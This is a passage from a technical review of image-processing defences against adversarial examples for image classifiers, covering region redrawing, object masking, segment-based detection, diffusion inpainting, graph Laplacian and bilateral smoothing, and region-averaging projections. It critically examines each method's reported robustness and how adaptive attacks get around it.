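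In the main tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Kabilan and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with each of six methods. I-FGSM is essentially PGD without the random start. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) ℓ2 attack search for the smallest change that causes an error. JSMA and the C&W ℓ0 attack change few pixels, but often by a lot. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with Defense-GAN in the last column. Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest match that a generative network trained on digits can produce.

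| Attack | No defence | Black-and-white conversion only | VectorDefense | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.45 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| I-FGSM | 0.4 | 97.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| C&W ℓ2 | 0.0 | 96.1 | 91.8 | 97.5 |
| JSMA | 0.0 | 32.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| C&W ℓ0 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 |

Against the four attacks that spread small changes over the image, tracing the outlines was slightly worse than converting the image to black and white. Tracing helped against JSMA, which adds bright white specks that Potrace can drop. It helped less against the C&W ℓ0 attack, which often blacks out parts of the digit that smoothing an outline can't restore.

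Redrawing also fails if the attack changes the shape of the digit. In one example, JSMA altered 40 pixels of a 6 so that it resembled a 0. VectorDefense redrew it as a clean 0, while Defense-GAN restored the 6.

Kabilan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about VectorDefense and used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which uses the real filter in the forward pass and a differentiable approximation of it in the backward pass. The attack succeeded, but the average successful perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 5.30, compared with 2.97 without the defence. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to turning about 28 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white instead of about 9. They did not report accuracy under this attack, so it is unclear how many digits the defence would protect if the perturbation size were limited.

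The method probably won't work on photographs. When Kabilan and colleagues traced the red, green and blue channels of CIFAR-10 images separately, the results often lacked simple shapes, and they did not pursue the approach.

### Keeping only the object

Black-and-white conversion may work on MNIST because it makes the background plain black again, leaving the attacker less of the image to exploit. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues tested this idea on photographs in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) by blacking out everything except the object.

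Vaishnavi and colleagues segmented a dataset of German traffic signs with a min-cut/max-flow algorithm, which they guided with pixels sampled near the centre of each photograph, where the sign usually is. The algorithm adds two nodes to the pixel graph, one for the object and one for the background. Each pixel has an edge to both, and the edge is stronger if the pixel's colour fits that label better. Neighbouring pixels of similar colour also have strong edges between them. The algorithm then finds the set of edges with the lowest total strength whose removal separates the two added nodes. That total equals the maximum flow the edges could carry between the nodes, which gives an efficient way to find the cut. Pixels still connected to the object node form the mask.

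MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, already includes object masks, so they did not use a segmentation algorithm for it. They cut out 32 × 32 images of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and boats.

They trained separate classifiers on full images and on masked ones, and attacked both with 10 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Dataset and training | Clean, full image | Clean, object only | PGD, full image | PGD, object only |
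|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 98.04% | 98.04% | 18.69% | 38.38% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 89.54% | 91.20% | 55.25% | 64.57% |
| MS-COCO, ordinary | 79.46% | 81.64% | 2.28% | 3.01% |
| MS-COCO, adversarial | 61.51% | 72.92% | 30.80% | 53.62% |

With ordinary training, masking raised accuracy under attack by 19.69 points on traffic signs but by only 0.73 on MS-COCO, where the classifier remained highly vulnerable. The largest gain, 22.82 points, came from combining masks with adversarial training on MS-COCO, so masking did not replace adversarial training, the computationally demanding part of the defence. The paper's conclusion gives smaller gains for the adversarially trained networks, 21.8 points on MS-COCO and 1.7 on traffic signs. The traffic-sign figure matches the improvement in clean accuracy, so it may be an error.

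The test also favours the masks. The attacker knew the classifier, which was trained on masked images, but could change only the pixels inside the mask and not the mask itself. The object filled about 25% of a traffic-sign image and 56% of an MS-COCO image, so with the same limit per pixel, the largest possible perturbation had half the usual ℓ2 size on traffic signs and three quarters on MS-COCO. A real attacker could also alter the background to make the segmentation algorithm cut out the wrong part of the picture. Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound.

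They also suggest that some of the gain may come simply from giving the classifier fewer inputs. However, they compared masked images only with full ones, and not with images that had the same number of pixels hidden at random, which would have helped to test this.

### Hiding one region at a time

An earlier detector, ML-LOO, estimates how important each pixel is to a classifier by blacking out each one in turn and recording how much the classifier's outputs change. In a clean image, a few pixels on the object tend to matter far more than the rest, while in an adversarial example the effects are usually more spread out. ML-LOO measures this spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and a second classifier uses it to judge whether the image is adversarial.

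This takes 1,024 extra runs of the classifier for a CIFAR-10 image. Al Bared and Nassar (2021), in *Segmentation Fault*, reduced the number by blacking out whole segments. Their detector does not remove the perturbation or recover the right label, so a system that uses it still needs a way to handle suspicious images.

They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that the detector finds a random adversarial example more suspicious than a random clean image. A coin toss would score 0.5. These are the results when the detector used all ten of the classifier's outputs:

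| What the detector hides | Time for 128 images | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels (ML-LOO) | about 45 s | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.829 | 0.967 |
| SLIC, 128 segments requested | 5.96 s | 0.812 | 0.773 | 0.826 | 0.959 |
| SLIC, 32 segments requested | 1.42 s | 0.814 | 0.755 | 0.805 | 0.934 |
| Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher, scale 100 | 1.63 s | 0.814 | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.926 |

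Using segments made the detector up to about 30 times faster with little loss of accuracy. Al Bared and Nassar prefer SLIC to Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's method, but their results show little difference between the two at a similar number of segments. In their sample images, SLIC produced 13 to 19 segments when they requested 32, and the other method produced 11 to 19 at scale 100.

The detector is still weak against PGD. An AUC of 0.773 means that in almost a quarter of random pairs of one clean and one attacked image, the detector rates the clean image as more suspicious. The attacks also targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the interquartile range low, but Al Bared and Nassar did not test this.

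*MSID* (Multi-Scale Inpainting Defense; Popovici, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses a similar procedure to decide which parts of an image to replace. The method first runs SLIC at three scales, with 5, 10 and 15 superpixels on CIFAR-10. It blurs each superpixel in turn, measures the effect on the classifier, and combines the three resulting maps. Popovici says the coarsest map should count most, but its published weight is the lowest, at 0.2 compared with 0.5 for the finest.

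MSID then groups superpixels by their effect on the classifier and masks the most influential groups. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, repaints the masked areas. The defence leaves a loose grid of original pixels inside each masked area to guide the repainting, and a final pass removes the traces of this grid. Without these guide pixels, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.89% to 46.67%. Hiding superpixels by blurring them gave 86% accuracy under PGD, compared with 79% for blacking them out, perhaps because a black patch looks unnatural and itself disturbs the classifier.

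The 87.89% accuracy was measured against an attacker who knew the classifier but not MSID. Popovici used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a sample of 512 images. Clean accuracy was 90.23%. When the attacker used BPDA and averaged the gradients over repeated runs to handle the randomness in the repainting, accuracy dropped to 74.21%. Another diffusion-based defence reached 79.83% in the same comparison.

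The 74.21% figure is the better guide to security, though it comes from one attack setup on one dataset. Popovici compares the 87.89% figure with the 67.73% reached by the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture. That comparison is unfair because the adversarially trained networks had no separate filter for the attacker to overlook. The thesis's summary gives its improvement over earlier methods under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 as up to 5.42 points, but its conclusion gives 9.68. The detailed results support the smaller figure as the gain over the best earlier purification method.

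MSID gives an attacker an additional target. The classifier's responses to the attacked image determine which areas the defence repaints, so an attacker could try to direct the repainting away from the perturbation. Popovici acknowledges that attackers might exploit the maps and calls for tests with a wider range of adaptive attacks.

### Classifying the regions themselves

Terzi and colleagues proposed extending IGE to classify the region graph directly, which would need a different kind of classifier. A graph neural network would repeatedly combine each region's values, such as its mean colour and position, with those of its neighbours, then pool all the regions into one prediction. Kabilan and colleagues suggested a related approach for natural images that uses a scene graph, a record of the objects in a picture and the relations between them.

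Such a classifier would not receive the pixel-level texture inside a region, but an attacker could still shift the region's mean colour. Changing a few boundary pixels might also join two regions or split one, which would change the graph's nodes and edges all at once.

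## Smoothing on a weighted graph of pixels

Merging either gives two regions the same colour or leaves them separate. A softer method keeps every pixel as its own node and gives each link between pixels (each edge of the graph) a weight, which is high if the two pixels are close together and similar in colour. Colour then spreads freely along links with high weights and hardly at all along those with low weights.

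### From an objective to a set of equations

Graph Laplacian smoothing looks for a new image z that stays close to the original x but varies little across strong links. Pang and Cheung (2016), in *Graph Laplacian Regularization for Image Denoising*, analyse this objective, which for a grey image is to minimise

$$\sum_i (z_i - x_i)^2 + \mu \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(z_i - z_j)^2$$

The first sum is the fidelity term, which keeps each pixel near its original value. The second is the smoothness term, which penalises differences between linked pixels in proportion to the weight w_ij of the link. A larger μ means more smoothing. A common choice of weight is

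$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_d^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(x_i-x_j)^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right)$$

where p_i is the position of pixel i. The constants σ_d and σ_r set how fast the weight falls with distance and with difference in brightness.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each z_i is zero, which after dividing by 2 gives

$$(z_i - x_i) + \mu\sum_j w_{ij}(z_i - z_j) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_i = \frac{x_i + \mu\sum_j w_{ij}z_j}{1+\mu\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

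Each new value is therefore a weighted average of the pixel's original value and its neighbours' new values. Because the new values depend on one another, a program has to solve all the equations together. In matrix form they are

$$(\mathbf{I} + \mu\mathbf{L})\,z = x, \qquad \mathbf{L} = \mathbf{D} - \mathbf{W}$$

W is the matrix of link weights, and D is a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each pixel's links. **L** is the graph Laplacian, in bold because plain L already stands for the loss. Zeng, Pang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Graph Laplacian Regularization for Robust Denoising of Real Images*, point out that the equations always have exactly one solution, because no eigenvalue of I + μ**L** is below 1. For colour images, they build a single graph and use it to solve the equations separately for each channel.

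### A speck and a step

Take a row of four pixels with brightness 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.80. The second pixel is a faint speck, and there is a real boundary between the third and fourth. With links only between adjacent pixels, σ_r = 0.1 and the position factor left out (it is the same for every link), the two links at the speck have weight exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The link across the boundary has weight exp(−18), which is practically zero. With μ = 2, the equations are

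$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.21 & -1.21 & 0 & 0\\ -1.21 & 3.43 & -1.21 & 0\\ 0 & -1.21 & 2.21 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} z = \begin{pmatrix}0.20\\0.30\\0.20\\0.80\end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows the solution, along with two variations on it:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Laplacian smoothing, weights from brightness | 0.226 | 0.248 | 0.226 | 0.800 |
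| Laplacian smoothing, all weights 0.607 | 0.260 | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.563 |
| Bilateral filter, one pass | 0.238 | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.800 |

With weights taken from brightness, smoothing reduces the speck's contrast from 0.10 to 0.022, while the step only drops from 0.60 to 0.57. The step shrinks to 0.20 with equal weights, so the unequal weights protect the boundary.

They also preserve strong specks. In the earlier example of a stray pixel at 0.55 in a sky at 0.80, each of the pixel's four links has a weight of only 0.044. The same settings move the pixel to about 0.61, so it remains clearly visible, whereas IGE absorbs it at r = 0.7. IGE's rule merges small regions more readily, but a weight based on two pixels' brightness is the same whether the darker one is a lone speck or the corner of a building.

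### The bilateral filter

The bilateral filter is older and simpler. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using the same weights as above. It doesn't require solving any equations because the average uses the neighbours' original values. In the example, the speck becomes (0.30 + 2 × 0.607 × 0.20)/(1 + 2 × 0.607) = 0.245.

Gadde, Narang and Ortega (2013), in *Bilateral Filter*, showed how to interpret this in terms of a graph. The eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian are patterns of brightness that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor λ acts as a frequency. A flat pattern has λ = 0, and patterns that change sharply across strong links have high λ. In the three pixels on the dark side of the boundary, the pattern (−1, 2, −1) has λ = 3 × 0.607 = 1.82. Laplacian smoothing multiplies each pattern by 1/(1 + μλ), which is 0.216 for this pattern and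 equals the fraction of the speck's contrast that survived.

Gadde and colleagues used a version of the Laplacian that adjusts for each pixel's total link weight. They found that the bilateral filter multiplies each pattern of this Laplacian by 1 − λ. Laplacian smoothing with μ = 1 would multiply it by 1/(1 + λ). The two factors are nearly equal for slow variation (0.90 and 0.91 at λ = 0.1) but differ widely for fast variation (0.10 and 0.53 at λ = 0.9). The survey *Graph Spectral Image Processing* (2018) likewise classes the bilateral filter as a low-pass graph filter, which keeps slow variation and weakens fast variation.

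The bilateral filter's treatment of fast variation is a fault when restoring photographs. On a test image with added noise, Gadde and colleagues found that the filter preserved edges but blurred texture, and raised the signal-to-noise ratio only from 20 to 20.65 decibels. A graph filter with a gentler response reached 22.64 decibels. A defence built on the texture hypothesis, however, aims to blur texture.

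### Smoothing again and again

A program can repeat the bilateral filter with the original weights or with weights it recomputes after each pass. With fixed weights, k passes multiply each pattern by (1 − λ)^k. Four passes leave 81% of a pattern with λ = 0.05 but only 6% of one with λ = 0.5, so details fade well before large shapes. Given enough passes, all connected pixels end up the same shade.

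If the weights change after each pass, smoothing can act much like merging. Pang and Cheung analysed repeated Laplacian smoothing with an extra setting, γ, which controls how much each weight is reduced when its pixels have many strong links. For γ below 1, slopes gentler than a certain threshold flatten out and steeper ones get sharper, so the image gradually breaks up into smooth patches with crisp borders. At γ = 1 the process resembles total-variation minimisation, and above 1 it blurs every edge.

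Pang and Cheung ran 40 rounds of smoothing on two clean artificial images. With γ = 0, a white disk kept its sharp outline, but a soft round glow developed concentric rings. These false edges correspond to the bands that merging leaves in gradual shading. Pang and Cheung settled on γ = 0.6 for ordinary photographs.

### Compared with merging

A single pass of smoothing has no sudden threshold. For two linked pixels that differ by d, subtracting one equation from the other gives a smoothed difference of d/(1 + 2μw). With μ = 2 and σ_r = 0.1 as before:

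| Original difference | Weight of the link | Smoothed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.011 |
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.029 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.130 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.287 |

At r = 0.9, IGE merges two 100-pixel regions whose colours are 0.061 apart but keeps them separate at 0.063, so a tiny change to the input can make a boundary appear or disappear. The smoothed difference between the two pixels rises only from 0.014 to 0.015 over the same range.

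The filter can magnify a small perturbation at boundaries of moderate contrast. For example, raising the original difference from 0.20 to 0.21 also weakens the link, and the smoothed difference rises by 0.016.

Weak texture also survives, because smoothing only shrinks the differences inside a region, whereas merging removes them. If the weights stay fixed, an attacker who wants a particular change δ in the smoothed image can add (I + μL)δ to the original. For the speck pattern above, this perturbation is 4.6 times as large as δ, so the attack is still possible if the perturbation budget allows one of that size. Attackers have also used Laplacian smoothing to shape perturbations, which they then tested against a bilateral filter.

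The other difference is that smoothing has an exact gradient. Zeng and colleagues note that building the graph and solving the equations are both differentiable, and they used this to train a denoising network, though they did not test adversarial attacks. If the weights are fixed, the gradient with respect to the original image is the gradient with respect to the smoothed image multiplied by (I + μL)⁻¹, which requires solving one more system of the same kind. If the weights change with the image, the gradient has an extra term, which standard software computes automatically. An attacker can therefore run PGD on the filter and classifier as a single function, without the approximation that BPDA needs.

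A defender benefits from this too, because it allows adversarial training through the filter and a more honest test of the defence.

### Bilateral filtering and BFNet

*Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (Ratzlaff and Li, 2018) uses the bilateral filter in three ways. Ratzlaff and Li reasoned that natural images, unlike adversarial perturbations, consist mostly of smooth patches, so the filter should push an attacked image back towards a natural one.

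They first chose the filter's settings by hand for each attacked ImageNet image. Depending on the network and attack, filtering restored the label the network gave before the attack for 94.2% to 99.2% of images. These figures are best read as an upper limit, since a real defender doesn't know that label and can't adjust the filter until it returns.

Next, they trained a small network to choose the settings based on the image. With Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.2% to 71.6%, and under the two most successful attacks it was 63.1% and 64.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. The attacks targeted the classifier without the filter, so these results provide little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about the filter.

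Ratzlaff and Li's third design, BFNet, makes the filter the first layer of the classifier, so an attacker can follow the gradient through both. They put it in front of Inception V3 without retraining the classifier. DeepFool then needed an average ℓ2 change of 148.29 to cause an error, compared with 0.43 without the filter. For L-BFGS, another attack designed to keep the change small, the figures were 90.52 and 0.67.

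An increase of more than three hundredfold is hard to believe of a filter that only shrinks fine variation. L-BFGS also got by with much smaller changes than DeepFool on the same network, so DeepFool plainly did not find the smallest ones. Tests with ℓ∞ limits point the same way. This table gives the percentage of successful attacks on BFNet with Inception V3, for FGSM and for a ten-step version with momentum:

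| Limit ε | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.2 | 21.0 |
| 0.3 | 46.6 | 42.2 |
| 0.5 | 63.2 | 52.4 |
| 0.75 | 90.8 | 53.4 |
| 1.0 | 99.8 | 70.8 |

The ten-step attack does worse than the one-step attack at every limit, though it should do at least as well. At a limit of 1.0, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey square, whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. A working attack would succeed almost every time at that limit, so the ten-step attack must have been getting stuck. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, in which a defence appears robust because it hides useful gradients, even though adversarial examples still exist. Even an exact gradient can be a poor guide if it is tiny or changes direction quickly.

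The comparison with the undefended networks is also unreliable, because the same six success rates appear for the ten-step attack on Inception V3 and the one-step attack on a second network. This looks like a copying error. Ratzlaff and Li do not report BFNet's clean accuracy on ImageNet.

The more credible results come from combining BFNet with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. At the usual limit of 8/255, with 20 steps of PGD:

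| Network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFNet, trained on PGD | 87.1% | 55.2% | 50.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, as cited | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.6% |
| Smaller BFNet, trained on PGD | 73.1% | 64.5% | 38.1% |
| Smaller BFNet, trained on one-step attacks | 76.5% | 70.6% | 12.2% |

The filter appears to raise accuracy under PGD by 4.8 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But Ratzlaff and Li compared their network with a published result instead of training an identical network without the filter, so differences in training could account for some of the gain. They suspect that CIFAR-10 images are too small to have clear edges and that the filter would help more on larger ones, but they considered adversarial training on ImageNet too computationally demanding to try. BFNet therefore does not avoid the computational burden of adversarial training.

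### A filter modelled on the retina

Light-sensitive cells in the retina pass current to their neighbours through channels called gap junctions. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a preprocessing step called the G-filter. Each pixel drives one simulated cell, and the current between two neighbouring cells is the difference in their voltages multiplied by a conductance, g_gap. Current also leaks out of every cell.

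This is Laplacian smoothing in electrical form. If the light were constant, the voltages would settle at the solution of

$$\left(\mathbf{I} + \frac{g_{gap}}{g_{leak}}\,\mathbf{L}\right)v = \frac{c}{g_{leak}}$$

where v is each cell's voltage relative to its resting level and c is the current produced by light. The ratio of the two conductances plays the role of μ. In the actual filter, the current rises and fades over 300 simulated milliseconds. The filter takes each cell's peak voltage and rescales the results to between 0 and 1.

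Every gap junction has the same conductance, so that one value sets the filter's strength. Yue and colleagues compared conductances of 5 and 0.5 nanosiemens, which correspond to μ of about 3.6 and 0.36 given their leak conductance of 1.4 nanosiemens. Because all links have equal weight, the filter cannot protect boundaries, and it blurs a step much as in the equal-weights row of the four-pixel example.

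They trained three classifiers on filtered greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.015 for FGSM and 0.03, just under 8/255, for 30 steps of PGD. They also tried turning random pixels black or white during training ("noise" in the table). Accuracy under attack was:

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, with noise | PGD, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.94% | 47.52% | 75.71% | 83.09% |
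| VGG19 | 70.89% | 68.41% | 69.92% | 69.13% |
| Inception V3 | 56.04% | 43.61% | 79.44% | 84.98% |

JPEG compression and reducing the number of shades left accuracy at only about 20% under FGSM and 10% under PGD. The best G-filter results come close to the roughly 89% accuracy the classifiers reach without an attack.

Yue and colleagues computed each perturbation on the classifier alone and applied the filter afterwards, so none of these attacks was adaptive. This probably explains why two of the noise-trained classifiers did better against PGD than against FGSM, even though PGD had twice the budget. PGD fits its perturbation more closely to the unfiltered classifier, and the filter removes more of its effect.

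Yue and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of the filter as a 600-layer network and passed gradients through it. FGSM and PGD then succeeded, with perturbations that looked like those against an unprotected classifier. The researchers conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient. This is consistent with their earlier measurement, in which DeepFool took more than ten times as many steps to find an error with the G-filter as with the other defences, but the change it needed was not the largest.

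They think this matters less for animals, because the brain sends no feedback to the retina. That may be a fair point about biology, but someone attacking a computer program can write the differentiable version just as they did, so the successful attack matters more for security than the 84.98%.

### Linking pixels of different images

*PeerNets* (Svoboda, Masci and colleagues, 2018) also averages over a graph, but inside the classifier and across images. At two points in the network, a layer takes the features at each pixel position and finds the ten most similar sets of features in a group of other images, the "peers". It then replaces the original features with a weighted average of those ten, using learned weights. A patch of blue sky, for example, is then described by patches of sky from other photographs. Unlike the filters above, this method produces no cleaned image, and it needs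 a network trained with these layers in place.

On CIFAR-10, with 50 peer images and results averaged over ten random graphs, the PeerNet's accuracy on clean images was 89.30%, compared with 92.73% for the ordinary network. Svoboda and colleagues then added a single perturbation, computed separately for each network, to every test image. When the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was 8% of an average image's, accuracy fell to 26.84% for the ordinary network and 83.32% for the PeerNet. At 10%, accuracy was 22.74% and 70.01%, respectively. However, a single perturbation for all images is a much weaker threat than one computed for each image.

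Attacks on individual images succeeded more often. With a limit of 0.01, FGSM changed the ordinary network's label for 71.1% of images and the PeerNet's for 17.7%. With a limit of 0.1, those figures rose to 89.7% and 61.6%. An iterative gradient attack with the same limit changed 59% and 22%. These attacks had full access to the network, which most of the G-filter tests did not allow, but the 22% probably still understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. The iterative attack was weaker than single-step FGSM even against the ordinary network. The random choice of peers also makes gradients noisy, and Svoboda and colleagues do not describe averaging them over many draws, as an adaptive attacker would.

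## What averaging over regions removes and what it lets through

The filters described so far all average pixel values over regions, so a perturbation gets through only if it changes those averages. Terzi and colleagues argue informally that little of it will get through. An attacker can perturb an unfiltered image in almost any direction, but a filtered image with p regions behaves like an image with only p pixels. For example, a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values to attack. With 20 regions it has only 60, one for each region in each channel.

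Terzi and colleagues' second argument concerns "virtual edges", the faint patterns they noticed in adversarial examples. In an unfiltered image, changing one pixel alters its contrast with only eight neighbours, so an attacker can place these edges precisely. In the filtered image, a region may border many others, in the extreme case all of them, and changing its colour alters the contrast along every border at once. They expect this to make the attacker less precise.

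They offer this as intuition and do not calculate how large a perturbation must be to get through. The algebra below is not in their paper but follows directly from the definition of region filtering and their published settings.

### Region filtering as a projection

Suppose first that the perturbation does not change which pixels belong to which region. In each colour channel, region filtering then multiplies the list of n pixel values by a fixed matrix P:

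$$P_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/|R| & \text{if pixels } i \text{ and } j \text{ are both in region } R\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where |R| is the number of pixels in the region. Averaging a second time changes nothing, so P² = P. P is also symmetric. A matrix with these two properties is an orthogonal projection, and this one moves every image to the nearest image, in ℓ2 distance, that has a single colour in each region. It splits any perturbation δ into two perpendicular parts:

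$$\delta = P\delta + (I-P)\delta$$

Averaging over regions preserves the mean of the adversarial perturbation in each region and removes the deviations from that mean, which sum to zero within the region.

For example, an attacker might change the four pixels of a region by +3, +1, −1 and +1. The mean change is +1, so the attack raises the whole filtered region by 1, and the filter removes the remainder, which is +2, 0, −2 and 0.

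The next table applies three perturbations of equal ℓ2 size to one channel of a 100-pixel region.

| Change to each pixel | ℓ2 size before filtering | ℓ2 size after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of +0.05 and −0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Independent noise with standard deviation 0.05 | about 0.50 | about 0.05 |
| Uniform shift of +0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging over a region of 100 pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of ten. It leaves a uniform shift of size δ unchanged, and that shift has an ℓ2 norm of √100 × δ = 10δ over the region.

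An ℓ2 budget puts some limit on how far an attacker can shift large regions. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can shift every region up or down by the full 8/255 in each channel, except where a colour is already near 0 or 1, and the filter does not weaken the shift. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes an earlier attack that puts uniform noise in smooth regions and withstands defences based on image processing.

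### The gradient for a fixed set of regions

An attacker can find the best colour shifts with an exact gradient. If z = Px is the filtered image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(Px, y) = P\,\nabla_z L(z, y)$$

since P is its own transpose. In words, the attacker computes the classifier's ordinary gradient at the filtered image and averages it within each region. If the gradient at four pixels of a region is 0.8, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient through the filter is 0.3 at all four. PGD with this gradient moves the region's pixels together and wastes none of the budget on texture that the filter would remove.

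In this example, the filter leaves the attacker with most of their power to raise the loss. For a small ℓ2 budget, the largest possible rise is proportional to the gradient's length, which falls from 0.94 to 0.60. For a small ℓ∞ budget, it is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which falls from 1.6 to 1.2.

An averaging filter can look far stronger than it is when tested against attacks that ignore it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a defence that replaces each pixel with the mean of the 3 × 3 square around it. Blurring removed 80% of the adversarial examples they had made for the unblurred classifier. When they included the blur in the attack, the average distance from the original image to an adversarial example did not increase. Unlike region filtering, blurring uses overlapping windows that ignore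 edges, so it weakens fine patterns without necessarily erasing them.

### What losing directions costs the attacker

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied what happens when an attacker may use only some directions. For a linear classifier that has to choose between two classes, let w be the difference between their weight vectors. If the attacker must stay within the directions that P keeps, the smallest successful perturbation grows by the factor

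$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2}{\lVert Pw\rVert_2}$$

If the attacker is restricted to m directions picked at random from d, this factor is close to √(d/m). Removing 99% of the directions therefore makes the necessary perturbation only about ten times larger. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four deep networks, using 1,000 images for each. With 1% of the directions left, the smallest perturbations they found were on average 10.4 to 11 times the size of the unrestricted ones. They concluded that the boundaries between classes are nearly flat close to ordinary images, which is why a formula for linear classifiers works so well.

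Because the formula takes a square root, the earlier estimate of 50 to 335 pixels per region for IGE's ImageNet examples gives an increase in ℓ2 size of only 7 to 18 times. That would still be a substantial obstacle, but the calculation assumes that the regions have no particular relation to the directions that affect the classifier.

Adversarial perturbations probably do have a component that survives averaging over regions. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) averaged the gradients of an ImageNet classifier over square tiles for 5,000 images and measured their cosine similarity with the original gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. It equals ‖Pg‖/‖g‖, where g is the original gradient and Pg is the averaged one,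 so a high value means that an attacker loses little by averaging. If the gradient values were unrelated, the similarity would be only about 1/6 with 6 × 6 tiles.

Ilyas and colleagues used tiles of that size to attack Inception V3 without access to its gradients, estimating them from the loss on up to 10,000 altered images per photograph. The attack failed on 4.6% of images with an ℓ∞ budget and 15.5% with an ℓ2 budget, compared with 11.6% and 30.4% without tiles. Tiles helped because they left fewer directions to estimate, so a filter that reduces the number of directions may make this kind of search easier. The evidence is indirect, since the classifier had no filter and IGE's regions are usually larger than 36 pixels and irregular in shape. Irregular regions can also help an attacker. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) perturbed superpixels and raised attack success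 by 2.10% on average over existing methods.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, allows a closer test of the "fewer directions" argument. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) proposed training classifiers on only the leading directions, and reported that this halved attackers' success rates. Carlini and Wagner tested the idea on MNIST with attacks that took the defence into account. Fooling a simple fully connected network took nearly three times the perturbation when it used 25 directions instead of 784, but the network was still less robust than almost any undefended convolutional network.

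They then projected the images onto the leading directions, converted them back into ordinary images, and trained a convolutional network on the results. This procedure is much closer to FAD, and the network was no more robust than one trained on the original images. The formula for random directions would have predicted a 5.6-fold improvement from keeping 25 of the 784 directions. The network probably learned to rely on the directions that remained. FAD's classifier could do the same, because it also trains on filtered images. However, principal components are the same for every image and spread across all of it, so the result does not establish whether averaging over regions improves robustness.

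### Borders between regions

The second argument, about precision, is partly right. As long as the regions stay fixed, an attacker can change edges only along existing borders. If the sky is a single region, for example, the attacker cannot hide a pattern in it.

Most regions do not border many others. If regions count as touching only when they share a side of a pixel, Euler's formula for flat maps implies that they have fewer than six neighbours on average, whatever their shapes, compared with four for a pixel. One region can border hundreds of others only if most of those have few neighbours. An attacker can also shift the neighbours to restore any contrast that should stay the same. The loss of precision therefore comes mainly from the size of the regions, and much less from how many neighbours they have.

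### When a perturbation changes the regions

So far we have treated the regions as fixed, but IGE computes them from the attacked image. Suppose two neighbouring regions of 100 pixels each have a colour distance of 0.17. At r = 0.6 the merge limit for this size is 0.159, so they stay separate. To merge them, an attacker has to reduce the distance by 0.011. Shifting every pixel of one region by that much takes a perturbation of ℓ2 size √100 × 0.011, or about 0.11. If each region moves halfway, the size is √200 × 0.0055, or about 0.08. The two regions then become one colour and the edge between them disappears. This assumes that the filter runs its round at r = 0.6 and that no other merge intervenes.

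More generally, if the regions have a and b pixels, the lowest cost of closing a gap q is

$$q\sqrt{\frac{ab}{a+b}}$$

which the attacker achieves by moving the smaller region further. The same formula gives the cost of preventing a merge. Two 100-pixel regions at a distance of 0.15 would normally merge, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.06 keeps them apart.

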